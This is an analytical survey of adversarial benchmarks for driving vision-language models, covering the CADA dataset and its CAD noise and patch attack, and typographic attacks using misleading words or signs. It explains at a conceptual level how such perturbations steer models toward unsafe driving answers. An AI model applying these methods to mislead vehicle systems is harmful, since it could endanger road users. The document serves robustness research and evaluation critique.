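# Adversarial question-answer benchmarks for vision-language models in autonomous driving

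## What an adversarial driving question is

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. Researchers have been adapting VLMs to cars since about 2023. A driving VLM receives camera images and a written prompt, and it either answers questions about the road scene or proposes what the car should do. Some papers call these systems vision-language agents (VLAs). Adversarial question-answer benchmarks measure how easily somebody can mislead driving VLMs. Benchmark builders alter a driving scene so that models misjudge it, ask a question about the scene, and compare the model's answer with a reference answer. Each benchmark item consists of one image or video, one question and one reference answer. Answering written questions about an image or video is a standard AI research task called visual question answering (VQA).

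A car on a dark city street is approaching an intersection with a red traffic light, and a vision-language model is asked what the car should do next. The reference answer is to stop and wait for green, and *Dolphins* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2023) shows its driving model planning to do that. Somebody then adds a faint pattern to the image. A person would still see a red light, but the model takes it for green and tells the car to drive on. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its attack with this failure, showing the car crashing. The new answer counts as an error because the question and the reference answer haven't changed.

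### From camera images to an answer

Wang and colleagues describe the usual design. A vision encoder turns the camera frames into numerical features, and a tokenizer cuts the question into tokens, the short pieces of text that language models work with. A large language model takes in both and generates output tokens. With $x$ for the images and $q$ for the question:

$$o = f_l(f_v(x), f_t(q)), \qquad y = f_p(o)$$

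Here $f_v$ is the vision encoder, $f_t$ the tokenizer, $f_l$ the language model and $o$ its output tokens. The last step, $f_p$, depends on the task. For question answering, it turns the tokens back into words. For driving, an adapter predicts waypoints (positions the car should pass through over the next moments), and other software then converts these into brake, throttle and steering commands. An altered image enters through $f_v$, so the language model receives damaged features whatever the question is.

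In *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sort driving VLMs by whether they output answers, driving actions, or both. They chose one model of each type, and the same three models appear often in this literature.

Dolphins gives answers. It takes video, text and a record of the car's past control signals, and Ma and colleagues present it as a conversational assistant, which they built on an open-source general model called OpenFlamingo. It needed 1.34 seconds per answer on a data-centre graphics card, so nobody should picture it steering a car in traffic as it stands. LMDrive does steer, though in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It runs there in a closed loop, meaning that its actions change what it sees next. (The opposite, open-loop testing, uses recorded inputs.)

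DriveLM-Agent does both jobs. Sima, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *DriveLM*, built it on BLIP-2, another general VLM. Wang and colleagues, however, describe the DriveLM model they attacked as based on LLaMA, a different language model, so "DriveLM" may refer to different systems in different results tables.

Driving questions usually fall into three groups, called perception, prediction and planning. Sima and colleagues base this grouping on how people drive. A driver first notices the objects that matter, then estimates what they might do, then chooses an action. Perception questions ask the model to identify, describe or locate objects. Prediction questions ask how those objects might move and interact, and planning questions ask which actions are safe for the car itself, called the ego vehicle. Two further stages connect the answers to driving. The behaviour stage picks one of five speed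 categories and one of five steering categories, and the motion stage produces the path as a series of waypoints.

DriveLM is distinctive because its questions form a graph. A planning question about a sedan can depend on a perception question about a pedestrian, and DriveLM-Agent receives the earlier question and its own answer as context for the later one. An attack that causes one wrong answer can therefore cause others. If the model has already said that a red light is green, it will probably get the next question wrong too. But Wang and colleagues point out that a mistake in perception may not affect later stages, and they designed their attack to address that difficulty. So a wrong answer about the colour of a light is weaker evidence of danger than a wrong answer about whether to stop. Questions about the same scene are also not independent tests, because one answer can influence another.

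### The clean datasets

Benchmark makers create adversarial items by taking clean items, meaning items as they were first collected, and changing the image or adding text.

DriveLM-nuScenes is the largest source per scene. It covers 4,871 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, with an average of 91.4 question-answer pairs per frame. Sima and colleagues count 144,000 pairs on perception, 153,000 on prediction and 146,000 on planning. Five domain experts designed the question templates, and human annotators wrote most of the answers. Some of the perception pairs come from existing annotations. Checkers inspected ten percent of every batch and sent the whole batch back if too much of it failed. Each scene has six synchronized camera images, a format that Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) kept for the competition described in *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop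 Challenge*. Six views make a scene harder to falsify, since an object that disappears from one camera may still be visible in another. The drawback of the templates is that a model can learn which answer usually goes with which wording. Researchers need text-only tests, which leave out the images, to measure how many questions a model can answer that way.

The Dolphins benchmark uses video, with up to 16 frames per scene. It is separate from the model of the same name and from the 32,000 training examples that Ma and colleagues assembled, mostly from labelled driving videos. Its six question types cover weather, traffic, time of day, the scene, objects and detailed description. Judging by these names, most of the benchmark tests perception, and none of the six types covers planning. The benchmark is also small. Wang and colleagues count 486 clean video questions in CADA, the adversarial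 dataset they made from Dolphins and DriveLM material, and these must come from Dolphins because DriveLM supplies still images. The benchmark was still in use in 2026, when Peng, Zhou and colleagues evaluated a defence against attacks with it in *NutVLM*.

LingoQA comes from the self-driving company Wayve. Marcu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *LingoQA*, collected 28,000 video clips of four seconds each and 419,900 question-answer pairs. An Action part (267,800 pairs) draws on moments when the car's behaviour changed, such as braking or a lane change, and a Scenery part (152,500 pairs) concentrates on what is visible. The questions cover nine competencies:

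- what the car is doing, and why;
- what deserves attention;
- identifying, locating, describing and counting objects;
- anticipating what comes next;
- reasoning about what would happen if something were different.

Language models helped to write the training questions and answers. People wrote all the questions and answers in the test set, which has 100 clips and 500 questions. Each test question has two reference answers, deliberately worded differently. A typical training answer is 17 words long, so a question can be answered correctly in many ways. To recognise these correct answers, benchmarks often use a judge model, which is a language model that scores an answer against the reference.

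Marcu and colleagues also measured how hard the clean questions are. People answered 96.6 percent of them truthfully, while GPT-4V, a leading general model at the time, managed 59.6 percent. Models have improved considerably since then, but an adversarial score still means little without the same model's clean score, because an attack cannot mislead a model on an item it already gets wrong.

### The definition

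Wang and colleagues credit a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and co-workers with introducing adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to mislead deep learning models, often through changes that people cannot see. Early attacks mostly targeted image-recognition models. Researchers later applied the idea to vehicle detection and lane detection, and then to driving VLMs.

Write a clean item as $(x, q, a)$: an image or video $x$, a question $q$ and a reference answer $a$. An adversarial item is then

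$$(x + d,\; q,\; a) \quad \text{with} \quad \|d\| \le e$$

where the attacker has chosen the change $d$ so that the model answers wrongly. Two conditions hold it in check. The size of $d$ may not exceed $e$, and $a$ must still be the correct answer to $q$ after the change.

The number $e$ is the perturbation budget. In most papers it limits the largest change to any single pixel value. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. On a scale that runs from 0 to 1 instead, a budget of 0.02 lets every value in the picture move up or down by about five of those steps. Peng and colleagues note a common alternative, the $L_2$ norm, which limits the combined size of all the changes and so allows a few pixels to change a lot. They also separate whole-image changes from patches. A patch replaces one region completely and leaves the rest alone:

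$$x' = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot p$$

Here $M$ is a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, $p$ is the content of the patch, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Because anyone can see the patch, limiting its pixel values makes no sense. Its area and location need limits instead.

The condition on the answer gets less attention than the budget, but an item that violates it is invalid. Suppose an attacker repaints the traffic light so that it looks green to everybody. A careful person who saw only that image would say "drive on", and the benchmark would mark this as an error, penalising accurate vision. The budget is partly meant to prevent this, on the assumption that a small change doesn't alter the visible facts. That assumption is usually reasonable for faint noise over a whole image. It is less reliable for patches, because a distant traffic light may occupy only a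 few dozen pixels, and a modest patch can cover it.

The benchmark's builders have to make sure that an altered camera image still contains the evidence needed to answer the question. If the alteration hides a red light, the model cannot be faulted for failing to answer "stop", even though the real light is still red and stopping is still the correct action. An attack that hid a light from the camera of a car on the road would nevertheless be a serious matter.

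Some benchmarks also let the attacker modify the question. In the CVPR 2026 challenge, participants could append a suffix, and the organisers gave a question zero points unless it still began with its exact original text. Even under this rule, enough added text can still change the question's meaning so that $a$ is no longer the answer.

Wang and colleagues define an attack's aim as moving the model from acceptable responses, which fit the facts of the scene and comply with human rules, to responses that contradict reality or violate those rules. In practice they use a looser criterion, counting any fall in the evaluation score or accident-prone behaviour in a driving agent as success. An attack could therefore count as successful when the model gives the same correct plan in clumsier words and loses points for it.

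### Access to the model

To choose $d$ well, an attacker needs information about a model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the internals of the model under test, including its parameters, and can calculate which pixel changes will do the most harm. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the internals. Papers differ on what access remains. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker observe inputs and outputs, whereas Wang and colleagues consider even queries impractical for a car that operates in real time. Without queries, the attacker has to develop the item on another model, the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target. Its effect on a model other than the surrogate is called transfer.

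Adversarial noise developed on one model tends to transfer only partially to another. In 2024 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, DriveLM had a final score of 56.55 out of 100 on clean images, which fell to 39.58 under noise developed on DriveLM itself and to 49.06 under noise developed on Dolphins. Dolphins fell from 42.63 to 32.99 under its own noise and to 39.54 under noise from DriveLM. The transferred noise therefore caused a bit under half as large a drop as the model's own noise for DriveLM, and about a third as large for Dolphins. These results cover only two models and one attack method, so they are weak evidence for a general transfer rate.

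Once the altered images in a published dataset are fixed, they test how well the attack transfers to every model except the surrogate. A good result on the dataset alone can't show whether a model is robust or just differs from the surrogate in ways that make this particular noise less effective.

### Other tests of robustness

Papers on driving VLMs use the word "robustness" for at least four kinds of test, and results from one say little about the others.

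Optimised perturbations are the case defined above, in which someone has searched for a change that makes the model perform worse. The result estimates how badly the model can perform within a given budget, but it may underestimate the worst case because a better search might find a more harmful change.

A typographic attack uses readable words in the image to steer the model towards a wrong answer, and doesn't require the search that noise does. Zhang and colleagues found such attacks to be a persistent weakness of driving VLMs in the 2026 challenge. Checking that the attack leaves the correct answer unchanged is harder with text than with noise, because many words on the road are instructions that drivers should obey.

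Natural corruptions, such as fog, blur or heavy compression, degrade the image but aren't chosen to fool a model. Tests with them measure how well a model performs in conditions a car will meet in ordinary driving. A model that copes well with fog can still fail on adversarial noise too faint for a person to notice.

Diagnostic questions test for gaps in a model's ability using unaltered images. *Descriptor* (2025) introduces DTPQA, a benchmark that consists of very simple questions about traffic scenes, some from a simulator and some from real photographs, and records how far away the relevant object is. If accuracy falls with distance, the model has trouble with small objects. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks, from questions about single frames, through questions that require the model to combine several views and moments, to closed-loop driving in simulation. Such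 tests help readers interpret adversarial results, because a model that cannot make out a traffic light at fifty metres in a clean image will also fail on the altered one, and that failure should not be attributed to the attack.

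## Altering the images: how the CADA dataset was built

CADA is a collection of 18,808 adversarial driving items. Wang and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, along with Cascading Adversarial Disruption (CAD), the attack method they used to make it. They chose clean items, used a surrogate model to alter each image at four levels of severity, paired the altered images with questions, and had people check the newly written questions.

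The dataset has two parts. Scene-CADA consists of whole driving scenes with noise spread over the entire image. Obj-CADA consists of pictures of traffic signs, each with a visible patch somewhere in the picture.

### The clean items

Wang and colleagues started with 486 video questions from the Dolphins benchmark, 4,076 questions about DriveLM camera images, and 140 traffic-sign images. Each clean item has four altered versions, which gives the total:

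$$4 \times (486 + 4{,}076 + 140) = 1{,}944 + 16{,}304 + 560 = 18{,}808$$

DriveLM supplies 87 percent of CADA, so a single score for the whole dataset would mostly reflect performance on DriveLM. Wang and colleagues avoid this by reporting the parts separately, with the Dolphins model answering the video questions and the DriveLM model answering the camera-image questions. The CAD attack is meant to disrupt the whole chain from perception to planning, but the Dolphins benchmark has no planning questions, so only the DriveLM questions can test whether the attack changes what a model plans to do.

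The models do poorly on many of the items with unaltered images. Dolphins scores 44.88 out of 100 on the video questions, and DriveLM scores 53.55 on its own questions. An attack can therefore lower either score by only about half of the scale.

### What the perturbation is meant to do

To choose a harmful change, an attacker needs a way to compare pictures with meanings. Some vision-language models turn a picture into one list of numbers and a sentence into another, and the two lists are close together when the sentence fits the picture. Using such a model as a surrogate, a program can search for small pixel changes that move the picture closer to one sentence and further from another. Wang and colleagues combine three aims in their search.

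One aim of the alterations is to move the image closer to a false description of the scene. If the original image shows a red light and a queue of cars, the false description might include a green light and an open road. Wang and colleagues call this decision chain disruption, and they use it because a mistake in perception may leave later answers intact. For example, a model that gets the colour of a van wrong will usually still stop behind it. If the model misperceives the light, the van and the road ahead, it has less correct evidence for answering the planning question.

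CAD also aims to reverse how safe the scene looks, which Wang and colleagues call risky scene induction. A surrogate VLM interprets the scene and identifies which misreading would be dangerous. The perturbation then alters the image to encourage that misreading. This is meant to fit the attack to the traffic situation, since an error that causes a crash at a junction may be harmless on an empty motorway. A benchmark would count an error in either direction, although braking unnecessarily is usually less harmful than failing to brake.

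The remaining aim is to move the surrogate's representation of the altered image away from its representation of the original. This doesn't require a false account, and it weakens the correct evidence even where the false account fails to mislead the model. Used alone, however, it would produce arbitrary errors, many of them harmless.

All of these aims concern the whole scene, so the attack should affect some questions much more than others. For example, a night scene that CAD has made to look safe still looks like night. An item in CADA counts as adversarial because of how Wang and colleagues made it, whether or not it fools the model under test. Many items evidently don't fool DriveLM, which keeps 88 percent of its clean score at the highest severity.

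### Pairing the images with questions

Scene-CADA keeps the original questions and reference answers. This takes little work, and it means the wording of the questions can't explain a drop in score. But Scene-CADA keeps the flaws in its sources too, including DriveLM's templates and any mistakes by DriveLM's annotators. It also relies entirely on the assumption that the original answer is still correct for the altered image.

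Obj-CADA needed new questions because a patch affects only one region of an image, and a question about the weather would be a poor test of whether the patch works. Wang and colleagues had GPT, OpenAI's language model, draft questions about the signs, and three groups of annotators corrected the drafts. Peng and colleagues list the three types of sign as mandatory, prohibition and warning.

Checking that a person can still answer a question is separate from correcting its text. An annotator can confirm from the clean sign that the speed limit is 60, but has to look at the patched sign to confirm that the number is still readable. The annotator has to repeat this second check at each severity because the patch grows.

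### Whether the old answer is still correct

CADA's noise can change a pixel by at most 0.02 at level 1, or about 5 colour steps, and by at most 0.08 at level 4, or about 20 steps. A change of 20 steps can be visible as grain on a smooth surface such as the sky, but most large objects remain recognisable.

Small, dim objects are easier to erase. Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothing is 30 steps brighter than the road behind. At level 4 the attacker may darken the pedestrian by 20 steps and brighten the road by 20, which could erase any difference of up to about 40 steps. At level 1 the attacker could erase a difference of only about 10. CAD isn't designed to erase pedestrians, and a search guided by a surrogate would probably not do so often. Still, the pixel limit alone doesn't guarantee that the evidence survives, and it protects less at each higher level.

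Patches are a more obvious threat to the answer, because Wang and colleagues placed them at random, and a random patch may land on the sign. The side of the patch goes from 10 percent of the picture's side at level 1 to 25 percent at level 4. A rough calculation shows how often this matters. Let the picture, the sign and the patch all be squares, with the sign near the middle. If $s$ is the side of the sign and $p$ the side of the patch, both as fractions of the picture's side, then

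$$P(\text{patch touches sign}) = \left(\frac{p+s}{1-p}\right)^2, \qquad P(\text{patch hides sign}) = \left(\frac{p-s}{1-p}\right)^2$$

where the second formula applies only if the patch is at least as large as the sign. Take a small sign with $s = 0.10$. A level 1 patch touches it about 5 percent of the time and practically never hides it completely. A level 4 patch touches it about 22 percent of the time and hides it about 4 percent of the time. A large sign with $s = 0.50$ is in a different position: every level 4 patch touches it, but none can cover more than a quarter of it.

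If all 140 signs were small, level 4 patches would completely hide about six of them. That is a large number compared with the effect being measured. On Obj-CADA, Dolphins loses about ten points between level 0 and level 4, which would be 14 signs if answers were simply right or wrong. Partial covering adds to the problem, since a patch that hides one digit of a speed limit also removes the answer. These invalid items become more common as severity rises, so scores would fall even if the patches contained nothing misleading.

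Peng and colleagues provide some evidence of the size of this effect, though they collected it for another purpose. Their defence looks for a patch and paints it grey, which removes the patch's misleading content but still hides whatever the patch covered. At level 4, Dolphins scored 50.86 with the patches in place and 53.64 after the grey masking, compared with 55.57 on clean signs without any defence. Taken at face value, a bit more than half of the loss came from the content of the patch, and the rest remained when the content was gone. This split is very uncertain, because the masking sometimes misses a patch or covers something else. At level 1, the masked pictures scored 58.82, about three points *above* the clean ones, and that gap is larger than either part of the loss at level 4.

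A variant of the same defence covered the patch with an alert sign, meant to warn the model, instead of grey. Dolphins' level 4 score fell to 47.46, lower than with the adversarial patch itself, even though nobody had optimised the sign to cause errors. Peng and colleagues attribute this to distraction. The result suggests that a benchmark with patches needs a control condition in which an ordinary sticker of the same size sits in the same place. Without one, nobody can tell how much of a drop in score is due to optimising the patch.

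A direct check of validity would be to show people only the altered image, ask them the question, and discard the item if they can't give the reference answer. This would have to be done separately at every level. It would probably remove almost no items for noise at level 1, but it could change the result for patches at level 4.

### Four levels of severity

Levels 1 to 4 mean different things in the two parts. From level 1 to level 4, the pixel limit in Scene-CADA grows fourfold, while the patch area in Obj-CADA grows 6.25-fold. There is no reason to think that level 2 noise is as bad as a level 2 patch, so comparing the two parts at the same level is a mistake.

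The levels make it possible to see how a model's performance declines. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 review of camera-based driving systems, recommends "degradation curves rather than single-point results". The recommendation concerns weather, lighting and visibility, but the same reasoning applies to attacks. Two models can reach the same score at level 4 after one dropped sharply at level 1 and the other declined slowly, and a single score would hide that difference.

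A severity scale measures how much an image was changed, but the same amount of change may do more harm in some scenes than in others. *When and How Severely* (2026) compares how disturbances such as fog and random noise affect the path a driving VLM plans in different driving situations. Fog did the most harm in situations where the car had to comply with signals. Heavy random noise did the most harm when the car had to nudge to the right, adding 1.13 metres to the path's average error. The study concludes that safety limits may have to be set for each combination of situation and disturbance. If the harm from optimised noise also varies by situation, a level 3 perturbation in CADA could be severe for one scene and trivial for another, and the average over all scenes would depend on which scenes the dataset includes.

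The harm may also increase abruptly. *When and How Severely* tested 15,968 combinations of clip and disturbance. The model's path deviated by an average of 21.8 metres in the 34 percent of combinations where its written reasoning changed, and by about 4.1 metres in the rest. The average score could therefore decline gradually from level 0 to level 4 even if the model fails abruptly on individual items, at different levels. CADA is well suited to studying this because all four altered versions of an item have the same question. Researchers could record the level at which the model first fails each item, which would be more informative than the average score.

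### The scores from level 0 to level 4

Level 0 is the clean image. Wang and colleagues found the following changes:

| Model and material | Level 0 | Level 4 | Points lost | Share of clean score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, video scenes | 44.88 | 35.57 | 9.31 | 20.7% |
| DriveLM, camera images | 53.55 | 46.96 | 6.59 | 12.3% |
| Dolphins, traffic signs | 56.56 | 46.54 | 10.02 | 17.7% |

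The scene scores combine several measures, including one for wording, so a lost point doesn't always mean a factual error.

Wang and colleagues give the maximum drop on Scene-CADA as 16.53 percent. Neither model has a drop of that size. The figure is the mean of the two models' relative losses at level 4:

$$\frac{20.74 + 12.31}{2} \approx 16.53$$

"Maximum" thus refers to the most severe level, and the largest drop for a single model is 20.7 percent. The mean also gives the 486 video questions as much weight as the 4,076 DriveLM questions. If every question counted equally, the loss would be 13.2 percent. On the original scale, the average loss is just under 8 points out of 100. All these numbers correctly describe the same results, but a reader who sees "16.53 percent" without the table could easily think the models got 16 or 17 more questions in a hundred wrong.

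The two models' scores also decline differently. DriveLM loses most of its 6.59 points at level 1, and making the permitted noise four times stronger lowers its score comparatively little further. DriveLM might be answering many questions from their wording alone, in which case image noise can't affect those answers. Or the noise, which was developed on another model, may confuse DriveLM only in certain ways, and the weakest noise may already cause most of that confusion. The scores by level don't show which explanation is right, but testing DriveLM on the text alone could.

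The early drop makes DriveLM's result more convincing in one respect. The noise at level 1 is so weak that the reference answers are almost certainly still correct. If most of the loss had appeared only at level 4, it would be unclear whether the noise had hidden some of the evidence.

### How much evidence there is in 18,808 items

The dataset rests on 4,702 clean items. The four altered versions of an item share a scene, a question and a reference answer, and a model that fails at level 2 will usually fail at level 3 too. Statisticians correct for this kind of repetition with an effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would give an equally precise average. If $\rho$ is the correlation between a model's results on two versions of the same item, then

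$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{18{,}808}{1 + 3\rho}$$

The effective size is the full 18,808 with no correlation and 4,702 with perfect correlation. A correlation of 0.8, which seems plausible for neighbouring levels, gives about 5,500.

The DriveLM items overlap further, since many questions concern the same six camera images. If Wang and colleagues kept all of the roughly 91 questions that DriveLM has per frame, their 4,076 questions would come from only about 45 frames. They may have taken fewer questions from more frames, which would reduce the overlap. For conclusions about traffic, the number of distinct traffic scenes matters more than the number of questions, and it must be well below 4,076 unless they took only one question from each frame.

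Repeating the questions across the four versions helps researchers compare severities, because each altered item has its own clean control and the difficulty of the scene cancels out. They can detect a smaller drop with 486 questions asked at two levels than with two unrelated sets of 486 questions. It would be a mistake, however, to treat the 18,808 items as separate pieces of evidence when calculating a margin of error, or to assume from the large total that the dataset covers a great variety of road scenes. The 140 signs call for particular caution because they average fewer than 50 for each of the three sign types, so a handful of changed answers would move the score for a type by several points.

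### Release and later use

Wang and colleagues described CADA as a contribution to further research and promised to release the code and data once the paper was accepted. There is little sign that the dataset came into general use. The only clear outside use is by Peng and colleagues, who tested their defence, NutVLM, on CADA's video scenes and traffic signs in early 2026. They left out the DriveLM images, so their results cover at most 13 percent of the dataset's items.

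Peng and colleagues don't explain where they got the data. They use the name CADA for both the dataset and the attack, and they describe "superimposing adversarial patches generated via CADA" onto traffic signs, so it is unclear whether they evaluated Wang and colleagues' images or made new ones with the same method.

The uncertainty matters because the two groups' results differ. Without any defence, Dolphins' score fell by 4.17 points on the scenes (from 45.03 to 40.86) and by 4.71 points on the signs (from 55.57 to 50.86), less than half the drops of 9.31 and 10.02 points that Wang and colleagues had found. Yet the two groups' clean scores agree to within about a point on the signs and 0.2 points on the scenes. The groups were therefore probably scoring similar clean items in a similar way, and the discrepancy most likely comes from the altered images or from how each group processed them.

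The breakdown by question type shows where Dolphins lost points in the evaluation by Peng and colleagues:

| Question type | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Change, 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 47.75 | 44.06 | 40.79 | 38.16 | 35.40 | −12.35 |
| Traffic light | 62.20 | 58.09 | 58.00 | 63.70 | 59.03 | −3.17 |
| Time of day | 36.79 | 38.40 | 37.77 | 38.02 | 40.47 | +3.68 |
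| Scene | 47.45 | 48.29 | 47.45 | 46.73 | 46.69 | −0.76 |
| Objects | 37.04 | 46.05 | 40.00 | 38.24 | 33.82 | −3.22 |
| Detailed description | 38.96 | 38.24 | 39.12 | 36.50 | 36.44 | −2.52 |

Weather is the only question type whose score falls at every step, and it accounts for about two thirds of the net loss. Traffic-light questions are closest to the failure that motivates this research, but the model's score on them barely falls, and at level 3 it is slightly higher than on clean images. Answers about the time of day improve.

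Weather is also the type whose decline is hardest to interpret. People judge weather partly from haze and texture across the whole picture, which strong noise changes. Random noise of the same strength might cause some of the same decline, and that part would reflect image corruption more than adversarial attack.

The printed totals are also inconsistent. Peng and colleagues define the final score as the average over the six question types, but at level 4 they report 40.86, while the six scores in the table average 41.98. By the table's numbers, Dolphins lost about 3 points, a third of the loss Wang and colleagues found.

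Differences of this size are close to the noise in the measurements. For InstructBLIP, a general VLM, Peng and colleagues report a clean score of 38.19 in one comparison and 36.08 in another. Since scores on unaltered images can differ by two points, a change of one or two points after an attack is weak evidence of an effect. Three of the four models they tested scored slightly higher at level 1 than on clean images. They suggest that very weak perturbations occasionally act like data augmentation, the practice of varying training images to make a model more robust. That seems unlikely to explain much here, since the models weren't being trained on these images. A simpler explanation is that level 1 had almost no effect on those three models and their scores varied by chance. InstructBLIP's score fell at every step, from 36.08 to 30.60, so the perturbations aren't harmless in general.

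Other researchers cite CAD or work on the same models but make their own test material. Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, attacked Dolphins using 6,000 new images from a simulator, although two of them, Siyuan Liang and Aishan Liu, had worked on CADA. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) cites CAD but runs its tests on BDD100K, a collection of driving videos, and on 85 scenes from nuScenes. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the CADA paper, organised the CVPR 2026 challenge with DriveLM and Dolphins as targets, but entrants received 200 clean scenes in each phase and produced new perturbations.

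Attack researchers have reason to make their own altered images, since they need to try new methods on clean ones. New perturbations can also keep up with new models, whereas CADA's images were made with an attack and a surrogate model available by January 2025. But when every group makes its own images, a small drop in performance may be due to a robust model or a weak attack, which makes results hard to compare between papers. A public set of fixed images would at least let two groups find out why one measured a drop of nine points and the other four.

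## Misleading text in the scene and hard wrong answers

Unlike the noise in CADA's images, typographic attacks use words that people can read. A driving VLM can't defend against them by ignoring text, because it has to read signs for speed limits, lane closures and right of way. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found that, even without an attack, models had trouble with variations in traffic signs and with complex right-of-way situations, though they handled basic traffic rules well. Developers therefore have good reason to make driving VLMs pay more attention to road text, but doing so may also make the models easier to mislead with such text.

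### Why words in an image affect the answer

Chung, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography*, explain the weakness by the way these models produce text. A language model writes its answer one token at a time and predicts each token from everything that came before. In a VLM, the image is part of what came before:

$$P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}, v_1, \ldots, v_m)$$

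Here $x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}$ are the tokens of the question and of the answer so far, and $v_1, \ldots, v_m$ are the tokens that the vision encoder makes from the image. The model processes all of these tokens in one sequence, with no reliable marker separating the user's request from the camera evidence. Chung and colleagues argue that training blurs this boundary further, so that words in the image can match the question more closely than the rest of the image does. If the question asks for the number of cars, for example, a written number is already in the form of an answer, while the cars still have to be counted. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it and measured only the effect of the text.

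### The 2024 driving study

Chung and colleagues' study appears to be the first test of typographic attacks on driving questions. A language model wrote a false answer to most of the questions, and the researchers added it to the image as text. They tested four open models (LLaVA, VILA, Qwen-VL and Imp) on two sets of questions. The first set was 1,000 question-answer pairs from LingoQA about the scene and what the car should do. These may be LingoQA's 500 test questions counted twice, once for each reference answer. The second set was more than 300 questions about 100 images from the CARLA simulator, which involved counting or recognising things such as cars, people and traffic lights.

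The exact-match score is the share of answers that stayed word for word the same after the attack. Lingo-Judge, a judge model, estimates how many answers still agreed in meaning. Lower scores mean a more effective attack:

| Model | LingoQA, exact match | LingoQA, Lingo-Judge | Counting, exact match | Counting, Lingo-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 31.9% | 33.3% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Imp | 52.4% | 47.6% | 19.0% | 17.0% |
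| VILA | 47.4% | 54.2% | 17.0% | 17.5% |
| LLaVA | 50.5% | 40.2% | 34.5% | 34.5% |

Three of the models repeated their earlier LingoQA answer word for word about half the time, so in those cases the misleading text had no effect. Counting answers changed much more often. Exact match counts a single different word as a change, which should make the longer LingoQA answers look more fragile, so the gap between LingoQA and counting questions is probably real. In a separate comparison on counting, text aimed at one question left 39 to 49 percent of answers unchanged, while text aimed at several questions left only 1 to 4 percent unchanged.

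These percentages measure how often answers changed, not how often they were wrong. Chung and colleagues compared each answer with the model's own answer to the clean image, so an attack that happened to correct a miscount of cars would count as a success. They also don't report how often harmless added text changes answers. The two measures sometimes contradict each other. In one test of object recognition, 40 percent of VILA's answers were identical to the clean ones, yet Lingo-Judge accepted only 8 percent. Lingo-Judge should accept any answer identical to its reference, so it seems to be unreliable on answers this short.

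To compare text with noise, the study also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 when two images are identical. Noise developed on other models gave an SSIM of 0.64 to 0.69 and left 35 to 37 percent of the answers unchanged. Text gave 0.95 and left 7 percent unchanged. The 7 percent matches Qwen-VL's result in one of the counting tests, so the comparison probably covers one model and one kind of question. Chung and colleagues interpret the high SSIM as stealthiness, which is misleading. SSIM is high because the text changes only a small part of the picture, but anyone looking there could read it.

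### Real objects with misleading labels

For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of everyday scenes, each showing an object beside a note with an unrelated handwritten word. The photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases, including some traffic terms. Each photograph has two other versions, one with the writing painted over in the colour of the note and one with printed text in place of the handwriting.

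The blank-note twin is the control that CADA's patches lack. The note covers the same part of the picture with or without writing, so any difference in accuracy must come from the words. The printed twin tests whether digitally added text is a fair substitute for real writing. Averaged over the large models, the real and printed words had the same outcome (both misled the model or both failed to) on about 81 percent of the photographs. This is decent support for driving benchmarks that add text by computer, though the comparison doesn't cover rain, motion or distance.

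The large models had to choose between the object and the written word:

| Model | Blank note | Misleading word | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 39.1 |
| LLaVA 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 40.9 |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 14.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 39.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 27.9 |
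| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 2.7 |

With two options, guessing would score 50 percent, so Gemma 3 12B did hardly better than that once the word was there. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that larger language models reduce the weakness. The LLaVA models are the best evidence for this because they all use the same vision encoder, which was itself easily misled. But going from 7 to 13 billion parameters didn't help LLaVA, going from 4 to 12 billion made Gemma worse, and Llama with 90 billion did worse than LLaVA with 34 billion. Size seems to help only above some point, and the training of the larger models may explain part of the gain.

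### Driving results since 2024

The 2024 study counted any changed answer as a success. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, used a stricter criterion, which was whether the model made the particular driving decision that the attacker wanted. They had two general models answer DriveLM's chain of questions and searched for misleading signs that would work on many images. They also recorded how often each model made the targeted decision with no sign present:

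| Model and images | No sign | Misleading sign | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, images used in the search | 6.2% | 81.8% | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o, new images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 79.8 |
| InternVL, images used in the search | 29.4% | 54.7% | 25.3 |
| InternVL, new images | 33.1% | 51.3% | 18.2 |

InternVL makes the targeted decision about half the time when the sign is present, but the no-sign column shows that it often makes the same decision without the sign. The sign therefore adds only 18 to 25 percentage points.

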